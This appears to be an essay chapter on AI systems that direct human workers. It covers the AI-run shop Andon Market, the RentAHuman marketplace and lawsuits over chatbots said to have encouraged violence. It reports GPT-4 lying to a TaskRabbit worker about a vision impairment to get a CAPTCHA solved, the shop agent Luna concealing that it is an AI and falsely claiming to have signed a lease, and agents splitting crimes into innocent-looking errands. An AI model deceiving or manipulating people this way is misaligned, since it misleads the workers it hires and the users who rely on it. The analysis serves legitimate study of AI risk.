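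Luna's interviews lasted five to fifteen minutes, and Luna did most of the talking. It offered jobs to about half of the applicants, according to RetailWire, but turned down computer science students who were curious about the project, because they had never worked in a shop. It hired two people full-time.

Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It explained that saying so in a job listing would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Hiding it may well have helped with recruitment, since people in experiments have followed AI supervisors less readily than human ones. But anyone who worked at Andon Market would soon find out, because customers paid by picking up a telephone and telling Luna what they wanted to buy.

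When the shop opened, Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for text and Google's Gemini Flash-Lite for speech, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Reports from August differ on the text model: The Next Web still named Sonnet 4.6, while The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) named Claude Opus 4.8, as did TechFeed, a Japanese site summarizing an article in The Decoder. If the reports naming Opus 4.8 are correct, Andon Labs changed the model between April and August, and the early mistakes and the later dismissal came from different models.

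### Lost rotas and invented tea

The day after the opening, Luna lost the staff rota and had to email every employee to ask if anyone could come in. Moneywise reports that it also arranged for a technician and an Andon Labs employee to be at the shop early on a Sunday, although the employee was not working that day.

Luna also made things up. It told an NBC News reporter by phone that the shop sold tea, then retracted this by email a few minutes later. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* quotes the email, in which Luna blamed a tendency to invent plausible details "under conversational pressure". A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the explanation fits the faster speech model, which was more prone to confusion. Andon Labs then communicated with Luna only in writing, but this did not solve the problem, because Luna had also falsely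 claimed in writing to have signed the lease. Luna's false statements are harder to predict than those of Soviet managers, who lied to their superiors to protect a bonus, because Luna had no bonus to protect.

Luna tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, probably because it could not work the country menu on a website for finding contractors. It ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 extras on sale. A New York Times reporter who visited in April found no sign outside, no price tags and far too many candles, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026).

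Luna watched its employees through the shop's security cameras, which few human managers could do all day, but it sometimes misunderstood what it saw. In photographs of the floor, it repeatedly mistook an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. It was even worse at acting on what it knew about attendance.

### Late for 17 of 23 shifts

Luna wrote a handbook with an attendance policy six days before it hired anyone. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee was late to 17 of 23 shifts and once, when working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

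The employee tested Luna in other ways too. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) summarizes a 14 August post in which Andon Labs says that Luna approved a trip to buy snacks on the company card, then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, Luna wrote "STOP" to keep the employee from leaving the shop unattended.

Luna did not act on any of this, because the handbook had dropped out of its working memory. Andon Labs eventually told it to do "a deep memory search" for the rules and to think about whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the handbook and proposed a warning. Someone at Andon Labs replied that the employee had already had several formal talks and a written warning. Luna then reviewed the full history and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, the spending, the ignored instructions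 and general unreliability. It offered a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee.

Reports conflict on who gave the earlier warnings. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* and The Next Web say Luna gave escalating warnings for months. But 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), a Chinese summary of Time's report, describes Andon Labs staff talking to the employee in person. The second version is more plausible because it explains why Luna had to hear about the warnings from someone else.

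Andon Labs said this was the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee, though it admitted that "we had to remind her to act". The claim holds only for AI systems that manage people by talking with them, because Uber's software had closed drivers' accounts years earlier with no person involved. "Fired" also overstates what Luna did. Luna put the case together, but the company chose the moment, told Luna where to look, hinted at the answer and supplied the fact that turned a warning into a dismissal. We can't tell who decided without knowing what Andon Labs would have done if Luna had stuck to its warning.

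The company also replayed the case three times on each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. In a later test, the much older GPT-4o chose dismissal in a fifth of its runs. Andon Labs concluded that more capable models are more willing to dismiss employees, though three runs per model is a small sample. The replays also provide little evidence about Luna's main failing, which was not raising the matter at all. Petersson thought a human manager would have fired the employee much sooner. He also worried that developers are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly, which could make future AI managers harsh instead of lax.

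Luna was just as lenient with the next applicant, who had missed the first interview. It recommended hiring the applicant, as did the models in all 21 replays, which treated the applicant's frequent job changes as broad experience. After Andon Labs reminded the models of the dismissed employee's conduct, they recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 replays. Luna could not reach any of the referees, but it still gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring them. Andon Labs stopped the hire by insisting on at least one reference.

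### Whose employees they are

Andon Labs legally employs everyone who works at the shop, with guaranteed pay and the usual protections. In its launch post, quoted in Fortune (2026), the company wrote that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but added "For now."

This protects the staff, but it also makes the shop a weaker test of an AI principal. Luna can assign tasks and complain, but it can't withhold wages. Its employees have a contract with an ordinary company, and they could ask Petersson about any bizarre or illegal order from Luna. He has said the company would step in over an illegal or unethical decision. The employees may therefore follow Luna's instructions mostly because they trust the people behind it, much as the volunteers who obeyed a robot in a Polish laboratory may really have been obeying the university.

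The company is also liable for Luna's mistakes. Luna once approved a seven-day working week, which can require extra pay under California law. If a stranger hired people through an anonymous AI system, neither the stranger nor the workers would have anyone overseeing the system to notice such mistakes.

### The money, and a café in Stockholm

Luna predicted a profit within three months. The founders thought that unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, and they were right. The shop's balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later. By mid-September it was about $60,000, and an SFGate reporter found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

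The true loss is probably larger. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, nearly all of the $38,814 that had gone by August. Someone also had to pay for wages, stock, fittings and running the model, and SFGate reported that sales lagged far behind the cost of the model. Unless sales were much better than reported, Andon Labs seems to be paying some of the bills separately.

The company's second business with human staff is a café in Stockholm, where an AI agent called Mona advertised for a barista, read the applications, held phone interviews and made offers. In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas responded by setting up a "Hall of Shame" shelf where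 customers could see Mona's strangest purchases, according to Andon Labs (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Mona was no stricter than Luna. Together they approved all 26 requests for time off and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. Distill Intelligence's undated company tracker, *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates*, puts the café's sales at 44,000 kronor but doesn't give the period, so the figure isn't enough to tell whether Mona does better than Luna.

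In September Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform it runs these businesses on, for people who want to hand their own businesses over to AI agents. This gives the company a commercial reason to keep Luna in the news, and most of what outsiders know about the dismissal comes from the company's own posts. But the company is frank about Luna's failures in those posts, which is some reason to trust its account.

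### What the staff put right

Felix Carson, a clerk at Andon Market, told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that keeps a checklist. Luna tracks deliveries and writes to suppliers, while Carson and his colleagues do the physical work. When Luna tells him to check something in the back room, he sometimes ignores it because going would leave the shop floor unattended. The dismissed employee also disobeyed Luna about leaving the floor, but did so to go out. Luna didn't understand the shop well enough to tell Carson's helpful disobedience from the other employee's harmful kind. Carson nevertheless calls Luna a "decent manager", mainly because it is flexible about time off.

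The staff also contributed things that nobody had to instruct them to do. They made customers feel welcome, and Luna wrote in Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business* that they "create warmth in the space" that it could not reproduce through a screen. The baristas in Stockholm knew, without being told, what happens to an egg in a fast oven.

In Williamson's model of control loss, each link in a chain of command loses part of the order. At Andon Market, the staff were the last link, and they corrected some of the manager's mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 percent of Luna's instructions make sense and staff quietly drop or correct three quarters of the rest. Then 95 percent of what happens in the shop makes sense, and a visitor who sees only the shop will think Luna is a much better manager than its instructions justify.

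But staff could fix only what they had the authority to change. In June, two psychiatry researchers from Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston, tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee in the shop could not take cash or a card because nobody had given permission. The researchers spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna over broken payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived in pieces. Staff also could not fix the choice of stock, which may be why the shop's accounts look so much worse than Carson's description of a working day.

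The setting may partly explain the staff's patience. Only a handful of people work there, so one conscientious clerk can change the whole result. They are also part of a famous experiment: Andon Market advertises its appearance on the front page of The New York Times, and some customers come only because an AI runs the shop. The staff can have fun with their manager's mistakes, for example by putting 22.5 kilograms of tomatoes on a Hall of Shame, while in another job such mistakes might only make the day longer. Yet even with guaranteed pay, a lenient boss and a harmless aim, one of the few employees took advantage of Luna for months.

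An AI with a harmful aim would find this kind of help harder to get. People have to know what an order is for to correct it. The baristas could reject the eggs because they knew what a café sells, but the staff at Oak Ridge could not correct a dangerous way of storing uranium until somebody explained the physics. If an AI principal hid its purpose, employees would often follow its orders literally, including the mistaken ones. If it revealed its purpose, employees who objected could use the same discretion to obstruct it, as Boston's housing clerks did when they lost files.

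But some jobs have their own standards of good work. An electrician will usually correct an absurd wiring diagram without asking what the computers are for, because he knows what safe wiring looks like. A weak AI manager could probably rely on this kind of help even for a harmful purpose, as long as each task looked like ordinary work.

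## RentAHuman: a marketplace where software hires people

Unlike the clerks at Andon Market, who could always appeal to the company that employed them, someone who runs an errand for an AI system they found online may not know who is behind it. The best-known early case dates from 2023, when the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. The model needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out, and messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment and could not see the images well, and the worker solved the puzzle.

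GPT-4 invented the excuse itself. The testers had asked it to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. But the testers did most of the practical work, which many retellings leave out. The idea of using TaskRabbit came from a researcher, and a researcher operated the site because GPT-4 could not browse the web during the test. The test was therefore weak evidence that a model could hire a worker by itself, though it was good evidence that a model might lie to one.

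### From prompt to payment

RentAHuman, which opened on 1 February 2026, lets an AI agent hire people without a researcher at the keyboard. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reports that the software engineer Alexander Liteplo built the site in a day and a half, with AI writing the code, and launched it with Patricia Tani.

The owner of an AI agent connects it to the site through a programming interface (API) or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving AI agents access to outside tools. The agent can then search people's profiles by location, skill and hourly rate. It either messages someone directly or posts a task and chooses among the applicants. The site holds the payment in escrow while the worker does the job and uploads proof, typically a photograph stamped with the time or place. Once the agent accepts the proof, the site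 pays the worker.

Most of the tasks are brief, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026). JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer who joined the site, gives examples such as checking that a shop exists at its address, and finding a tree that looks thirsty and watering it.

### Who posted the tasks

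For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 tasks that the site showed publicly on 20 February. Median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the tasks paid less than $10. Workers could do over 90% of the tasks remotely, although the site's home page told visitors that AI needed their bodies.

Clients posted 204 of the tasks through the website, 52 with an API key and 47 through MCP. About a third (99) came through what Mehta and Deshkumar call programmatic channels, meaning API keys and MCP.

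A programmatic post need not come from an AI agent acting on its own. A person can write a simple script that uses an API key, or can approve every message an AI agent sends. The count can also be too low, because software that operates a web browser looks like a person using the website. Mehta and Deshkumar found signs that software was doing much of the posting. One account published 20 tasks under three names, with a median gap of 28 seconds, and some posts told workers to send results to an address that works only on the client's own computer. But a spammer's script could leave the same signs, so they don't show whether a person or a model decided what to ask for.

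Workers could tell even less about who or what was hiring them. The site labelled the client as human in 300 of the 303 tasks, so at least 96 of the 99 programmatic posts carried that label.

### How much of it was abuse

Mehta and Deshkumar each read all 303 tasks and marked those that posed a security risk. They sorted these into six classes: account fraud, impersonation, reconnaissance, manipulation of social media, getting past login checks, and abuse of referral bonuses. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for their agreement on which tasks posed a risk, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. That figure cannot be right, because they also report disagreeing about 24 of the 303 tasks, which limits kappa to about 0.84. If each marked about a sixth of the tasks, as the final count suggests, the kappa was about 0.72, which is still fairly good agreement.

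The number of abusive tasks is less certain. The six classes add up to 35 tasks, but the total in the test of screening rules is 51. In seven of the 12 tasks in the largest class, reconnaissance, workers had to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. The coders also marked as a risk a task that involved meeting a man in Barcelona at half past seven with a cold soft drink. Some of the other tasks were plainly fraudulent, but a reader who thinks the library calls were harmless would count far fewer abusive tasks.

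The marketplace may not be unusually bad. Earlier research that Mehta and Deshkumar cite found that about 30 percent of jobs on Freelancer.com, where people hire people, involved some kind of abuse.

### Many applicants, few jobs

The striking thing about the data is how little work anyone did.

| RentAHuman on 20 February 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered workers, according to the site | 539,000 |
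| Public tasks | 303 |
| Places for workers in those tasks | 12,049 |
| Applications | 29,953 or 50,953 |
| Places filled | 295 |
| Tasks marked "completed" | 37 |
| "Completed" tasks with any place filled | 2 |

A task could have hundreds of places, such as an advertisement for 500 social media followers. Clients had filled 295 places, or 2.4 percent. The paper once describes the 295 as tasks, which would mean that nearly every task had found a worker, but its table lists 168 tasks as open and 50 as cancelled. The text also gives 50,953 applications, while the figures for the three channels add up to 29,953. The lower number is probably correct, since it fits the percentages in the same table. Either way, there were at least a hundred applications for every place filled.

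Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that clients were getting work without paying for it. One of the researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, sent a screenshot as proof, and never heard back. They think clients were systematically taking unpaid work this way, which would explain why 35 of the 37 "completed" tasks had no worker. One unanswered application is weak evidence for that. Clients could mark a task as completed whenever they liked, so some may have been closing tests or advertisements they had abandoned.

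Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, had much the same experience. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, he offered his time for $5 an hour, and no AI agent contacted him. He then applied for jobs himself. An agent called Adi offered $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic on behalf of a start-up, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. A third job was putting up flyers for 50 cents each. The client changed the meeting point while Rogers was on his way there by taxi, and he then learned that the flyers were not ready. After two days he had earned nothing, and every task was advertising for AI start-ups.

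A finished job could still end in a payment dispute. In March, a content creator spent two days returning a lobster to the sea and filming its release for a bot called Klawfman. The bot announced that his $270 had left escrow, but he complained that he had not received it. The people who ran the bot blamed the site, and the errand was not strictly automated, according to Futurism's *Liberation Day*.

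Tani told Becher in March that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs. That could be consistent with the 295 filled places if the site had removed many finished tasks from public view, or if business picked up sharply in the following weeks. But the company's early numbers warrant some caution. Two days after the launch, the company claimed to have over 73,000 people on the site, but Futurism's *Meat Space* could find only 83 visible profiles.

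### The site in late 2026

By early December, RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles. JURIST had reported 776,000 in July, so about 11,000 people joined in five months, after more than half a million had joined in the first two weeks. The page does not list the number of completed jobs.

The business also looks more ordinary than it did in February. The home page suggests hiring people to put a sign on a busy corner, compare designs or test an app. Customers can choose a worker or let an AI agent choose. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backed the company, reports in its profile *RentAHuman* that the company has a staff of three, collects data for AI and robotics firms, and has experimented with a laundromat managed by AI.

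Liteplo says in the same profile that the site was bringing in $20,000 a month within two weeks. Workers can pay $9.99 a month for a verified account, so 2,000 of them paying would bring in about that much. The profile does not break the figure down, but the site may well have earned more at first from people looking for work than from software offering it.

Finding willing people was easy for an AI principal, but choosing one, giving clear instructions, having the flyers ready and paying on time were harder, as they were for Luna at Andon Market. Models have improved a good deal since February, so those failures may become rarer, and the supply of applicants would remain.

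### The innocent agent

Russia's recruits usually know that they are committing a crime, even if they don't know for whom. Through a marketplace, an AI agent could hire people who know neither, by dividing an illegal plan into errands that each look harmless and giving each one to a different stranger. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, asks who would be guilty in such a case.

English law has long treated a human who commits a crime through an unwitting person as if he had done the act himself. Lawyers call the unwitting person an innocent agent. In the sixteenth century, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate a little and passed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, although he had not handed the child anything. It did not convict his wife, because she knew nothing about the poison.

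Most serious crimes require a guilty mind as well as an act. Saunders had a guilty mind, but if an AI agent takes his place, there may not be one anywhere, because the law treats software as property, which cannot intend anything. The table simplifies the five scenarios Krook works through.

| Scenario | User | Worker | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User has a lawful aim, AI agent turns to crime | Not liable | Liable if they knew | Not liable |
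| User wants the crime | Liable | Liable if they knew or chose not to ask | Possibly, for negligence |
| Nobody can identify the user | Nobody to charge | Liable if they knew | Unlikely |
| Several users give instructions | Depends on what each intended | Liable if they knew or chose not to ask | Unlikely |
| AI agents instruct other AI agents | Depends on intent | Liable if they knew | Very unlikely |

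Krook gives an example in which a user with a lawful aim tells an AI agent to make lots of money, and the agent hires people to set up a pyramid scheme. The user never wanted a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the workers thought they were registering a company and booking meeting rooms.

Krook also counts the AI agent as a party and finds no liability in nine of the twenty combinations of party and scenario. That count overstates the liability gap, because five of the nine involve the AI agent itself, which no court could punish today, and a victim needs only one guilty person in each scenario. Existing law works when the user intends the crime.

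The gap is wider than Krook suggests on one point, however. If the AI agent commits a worse crime than the user asked for, Krook would hold the user responsible for anything of the same kind that the user foresaw as possible. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that test in Jogee in 2016. Foresight is now only evidence of intent, so a user who merely suspected what the agent might do would be harder to convict.

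Civil law has gaps too. An AI agent cannot be a party to a contract, so a worker who isn't paid must work out whether to sue the agent's owner, its developer or the marketplace. JURIST adds that the more exactly software specifies a task, the stronger the worker's case for being classified as an employee.

### Who should carry the risk

Krook rejects punishing AI agents themselves, because anyone can open a new account and start another copy, and instead aims the proposals at people and companies. Users would commit an offence by knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards. They would also face strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for dangers that had become common knowledge. Krook compares this to English law on dangerous animals, under which a keeper who knows that an animal is dangerous is liable for the harm it does after escaping. Krook acknowledges that the offence of bypassing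 safeguards could also catch researchers looking for weaknesses, so it would need an exception for them.

For developers, Krook borrows an idea from Australian law, which can infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies. A firm that released an AI agent with hardly any testing could count as reckless even if no individual employee was. Developers would also be strictly liable for harm on the scale of a chemical spill, whether or not they had been careless.

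Krook is less consistent about workers. In the introduction and conclusion, Krook proposes strict liability for them too, where the risks are common knowledge. But in the detailed discussion, Krook keeps the existing rule that a helper must at least know the essential facts of the crime, and adds a duty to take reasonable care. A worker who accepted a huge money transfer from an AI agent without asking about it would breach that duty.

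The duty of care is a much better proposal than strict liability. Strict liability makes sense for a chemical company, which can inspect its own tanks, but someone paid $25 to photograph a building can't inspect the plan the photograph is for. They may find nothing suspicious, however careful they are. Punishing them anyway would abolish the innocent agent rule in the situation it was made for.

Police would also be tempted to stop at the worker, who, as Krook notes, may be the only human they can identify when the user is hidden. Convictions would then look like success even if police never caught whoever gave the orders, and Russia has shown how cheaply organizers can replace such workers. Strict liability would discourage reporting too. A worker who realizes a week later what an errand was for is a valuable witness, but would have to confess to a crime to come forward.

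The counterargument is that workers who risk prosecution ask more questions. A duty of care would give them most of the same incentive, while protecting workers who asked but were told a convincing lie.

### Screening the tasks

Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules, which looked for certain words and for suspicious combinations of price and number of places. Together the rules flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, 51 of which the researchers had marked as abuse. One rule, which looked for tasks offering many places at a low price, flagged 35.

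This result probably overstates how well the rules work, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after reading and labelling every task, then tested them on the same tasks. They also settled the labels of two borderline tasks after the rules had caught them. A fair test would use tasks from a later month, when clients might also have learned to phrase their requests differently. Still, the rules would cost almost nothing to run, and the site seemed to have no screening at the time.

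Screening of this kind works best against crude requests. It checks one task at a time, so a plan divided into harmless-looking errands would pass. The marketplace could compare tasks and look for several that concern the same person or address, which would catch a client who used a single account. A client who spread the errands over several accounts, or over rival marketplaces where no one company would see them all, would be much harder to spot.

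Owners can also limit what their agents do. Sazabi, whose AI agent can connect to RentAHuman, lets customers make the connection read-only or switch off individual tools, so an agent could search for workers but not post tasks or pay. Mehta and Deshkumar want connections like this to require human approval for risky categories of task. This would help a well-meaning user whose agent drifts into a pyramid scheme, but it wouldn't stop a user who intends the crime, since that user would approve every task.

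### Knowing who is asking, and why

Identity checks on clients would do more to address the hidden user, the scenario where the law helps least. RentAHuman's verified accounts are for workers. According to its instructions for developers, someone connecting an AI agent can either pair it with a human operator or let it register itself. Requiring the pairing and checking the operator's identity would give police and unpaid workers the operator's name. The technical connection through MCP is not enough for this. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that MCP lets systems work together but does not establish that anyone trustworthy has delegated the task.

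The company could probably manage such checks. It already refused to offer tasks to the JURIST writer because he was registering from Iran, and many clients pay by card, which leaves a record. But criminals can buy or borrow identities, and they could easily find someone willing to lend one on a marketplace for hiring strangers. Checks would therefore stop careless clients but only slow determined ones.

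It seems that a marketplace should at least tell workers when a client is software, and Mehta and Deshkumar propose showing whether each task came through the website, an API key or MCP. Disclosure might make workers more cautious, since participants in experiments followed unethical instructions less often from an AI supervisor than from a human one. But most workers on a site called RentAHuman presumably expect an AI client already, so the name of the person or company responsible for the agent would be more useful to them.

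A right to know the purpose of a task would be the strongest protection, because a worker is an innocent agent only as long as they don't know what the task is for. But some honest clients need secrecy, such as a shop chain that sends in mystery customers. More seriously, a dishonest client can invent a purpose, which may be worse than giving none. Caspar's volunteers who had heard a reason for the study disobeyed orders to give shocks less than half as often as those who had not.

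The marketplace could reduce the harm by requiring clients to state a task's purpose in writing, under a verified name, before it accepted the task. It could withhold the statement from a mystery shopper until the job was over. A false statement would be evidence against the client and would help the worker show that they had been deceived.

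## People persuaded to act by chatbots

RentAHuman's workers wanted money, but someone who believes in a cause or has fallen in love may do far more without pay. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, and a few have done dangerous things after long conversations with one. The best-documented case happened in England in 2021.

### Chail and the crossbow

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer in the private grounds of Windsor Castle met Jaswant Singh Chail, a 19-year-old wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow. Chail told the officer he was there to kill the Queen, and surrendered at once. Three weeks earlier he had joined Replika, an app for creating AI companions, and made one called Sarai.

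Chail soon told Sarai that he was an assassin. According to Krook, Sarai replied "I'm impressed", and when he said that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied "That's very wise". *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 years* (Lee, 2023) reports that when he said he had to try, Sarai agreed. But when he said he would probably die, Sarai told him that his purpose was to live.

The judge's chronology in Hilliard (2023), *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, shows that the chatbot, Sarai, played a limited part and supplied neither the target nor the weapon. Chail conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar, and applied for police and military jobs partly to get near the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November, before joining Replika on 2 December.

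Dr Brown, a psychiatrist who was treating Chail, believed that loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Professor Blackwood, a psychiatrist instructed by the prosecution, thought the chatbot's supportive programming may have reinforced Chail's intentions, but did not think he had been psychotic. The judge decided that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day and had the delusion that he was speaking to an angel through the app. But he found that Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill. He sentenced Chail to nine years, beginning in a secure hospital.

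Krook writes that the judge found that the chatbot's words were part of the reason for the crime. But the sentencing remarks contain only the psychiatrists' opinions about the chatbot's encouragement, and no finding on how much it mattered.

Sarai may also have helped to end the attack. Chail told the police that while hiding in the grounds he remembered its remark that his purpose was to live, and the judge accepted that this was why he gave up. The chatbot had gone along with nearly everything he said, including two contradictory ideas, so it would have been a poor recruiter for anyone who wanted the Queen dead.

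### The truck that never came

Chail brought his own plan to the chatbot, but a lawsuit filed in March 2026 alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini invented one for Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida. Gavalas first talked to Gemini about trouble in his marriage. He came to regard it as his wife, and about two months later he killed himself. His father found some 2,000 pages of conversation on his son's computer and sued Google.

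According to the suit, Gemini told Gavalas that it needed a robotic body and sent him on missions to get one. In late September 2025 he went to a storage facility near Miami airport with knives and tactical gear to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot. *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) also reports the allegation that he was to stage a "catastrophic accident" and destroy all records and witnesses. No truck came. On 1 October Gemini allegedly sent him back for a medical mannequin and gave him a door code that did not work, then told him the mission had been compromised and he should withdraw.

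The Wall Street Journal read some of the transcripts. *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* (Jargon, 2026) reports that Gemini reminded Gavalas several times that it was a language model engaged in role play, and sometimes tried to end the conversation, but the story then resumed. Google replied that it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, that Gemini had told Gavalas it was AI and referred him to a crisis line many times, and that "AI models are not perfect".

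If the suit's account is accurate, Gavalas showed a commitment that few employers could buy. He had quit his job, and he travelled armed to a strange building for no pay. But he accomplished nothing there because the robot and the truck did not exist. The addresses were real, which the family's lawyer thinks helped to convince him. Gemini's reminders about role play suggest that it was continuing a story rather than pursuing a plan, so it may be wrong to call it a principal. An AI system that had a plan would need to know much more about what was inside the building.

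### The states against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the complaint contains ten counts, including negligence and public nuisance, and cites the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has insisted that ChatGPT was not responsible and only gave him factual information, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026).

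Eight more states sued on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. They want changes to the product, damages and civil penalties. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want the courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models' values are aligned with human values. In a statement printed in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI said that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system could be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

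Private lawsuits make similar claims. The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old in Connecticut, say that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her before he killed her. A woman in California says that ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusion and that OpenAI knew he was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. OpenAI responded that it had kept improving how ChatGPT recognizes distress and calms conversations.

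These are all allegations by people trying to win a case. Even if the courts accept every one, most describe a chatbot that informed or agreed with someone who already had a grievance or a target. That is a serious charge against a product, but it is weak evidence that a chatbot can pick its own target and persuade a stranger to act against it. Only the Gavalas suit alleges something close to that.

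### What the experiments measured

Experiments measure how chatbots affect ordinary people, in much milder ways than the worst cases, which are the subject of lawsuits. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They measured agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The most persuasive set-up moved people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points if they had disagreed at first. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained. Models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the more persuasive versions also got more of their facts wrong. Tailoring the argument to the individual added very little.

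Elections seem harder to influence. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about ten points. The researchers asked people how they intended to vote but did not observe their votes.

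Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested something a little closer to behaviour in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). Their 1,242 participants took a quiz and earned a bonus for right answers, while either a person, who could also earn a bonus, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards a particular answer, right or wrong. Participants followed the model about 7.6 percentage points more often than they followed the human persuaders. When the model argued for wrong answers, participants who listened to it lost money, but the sums were small and they had to decide on the spot.

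### From an answer to an act

Changing an answer takes one click, in private, a minute after hearing the argument, whereas burning down a warehouse means buying petrol, travelling there and deciding again at each stage to continue. The person can reconsider overnight, talk to a friend or lose his nerve. Chail spent about two hours in the castle grounds before he changed his mind.

People often fail to act even on harmless intentions. In 2006, the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions, mostly about matters such as exercise and health. Intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behaviour by only 0.36. The gap would probably be much larger for an act that could put someone in prison.

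A small average effect could still matter among people who are already close to acting. Suppose, with invented figures, that willingness to do something reckless for a chatbot follows a bell curve, and that only people more than four standard deviations above the average would do it, which is about 3 in 100,000. If conversations raised everyone's willingness by 0.3 standard deviations, about 11 in 100,000 would do it, more than three times as many, though hardly anyone would notice a change in the typical user.

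The experiments can't show whether this happens. On those figures, a sample of 77,000 would contain two or three such people at the start, and asking about tax policy would not identify them. The conversations were also brief, whereas Gavalas talked to Gemini for weeks. Long relationships may have a much stronger effect than a single debate, but researchers could not ethically try to create a relationship like his.

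### Campaigning for a model

Some users have acted on a model's behalf without being asked. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model that many people found warmer. Users protested online under the tag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, which could still have been hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, without success.

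In a 2026 study of the first protest, Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts. Some users had built GPT-4o into their work, while others described it as a companion. Lai found that the loss of choice angered people and turned private complaints into a campaign about users' rights. Much of this resembles what customers do when any firm withdraws a product they like, and it could have happened without GPT-4o wanting anything. But the users, who could only complain, kept a model running for about six months after its owner had tried to remove it.

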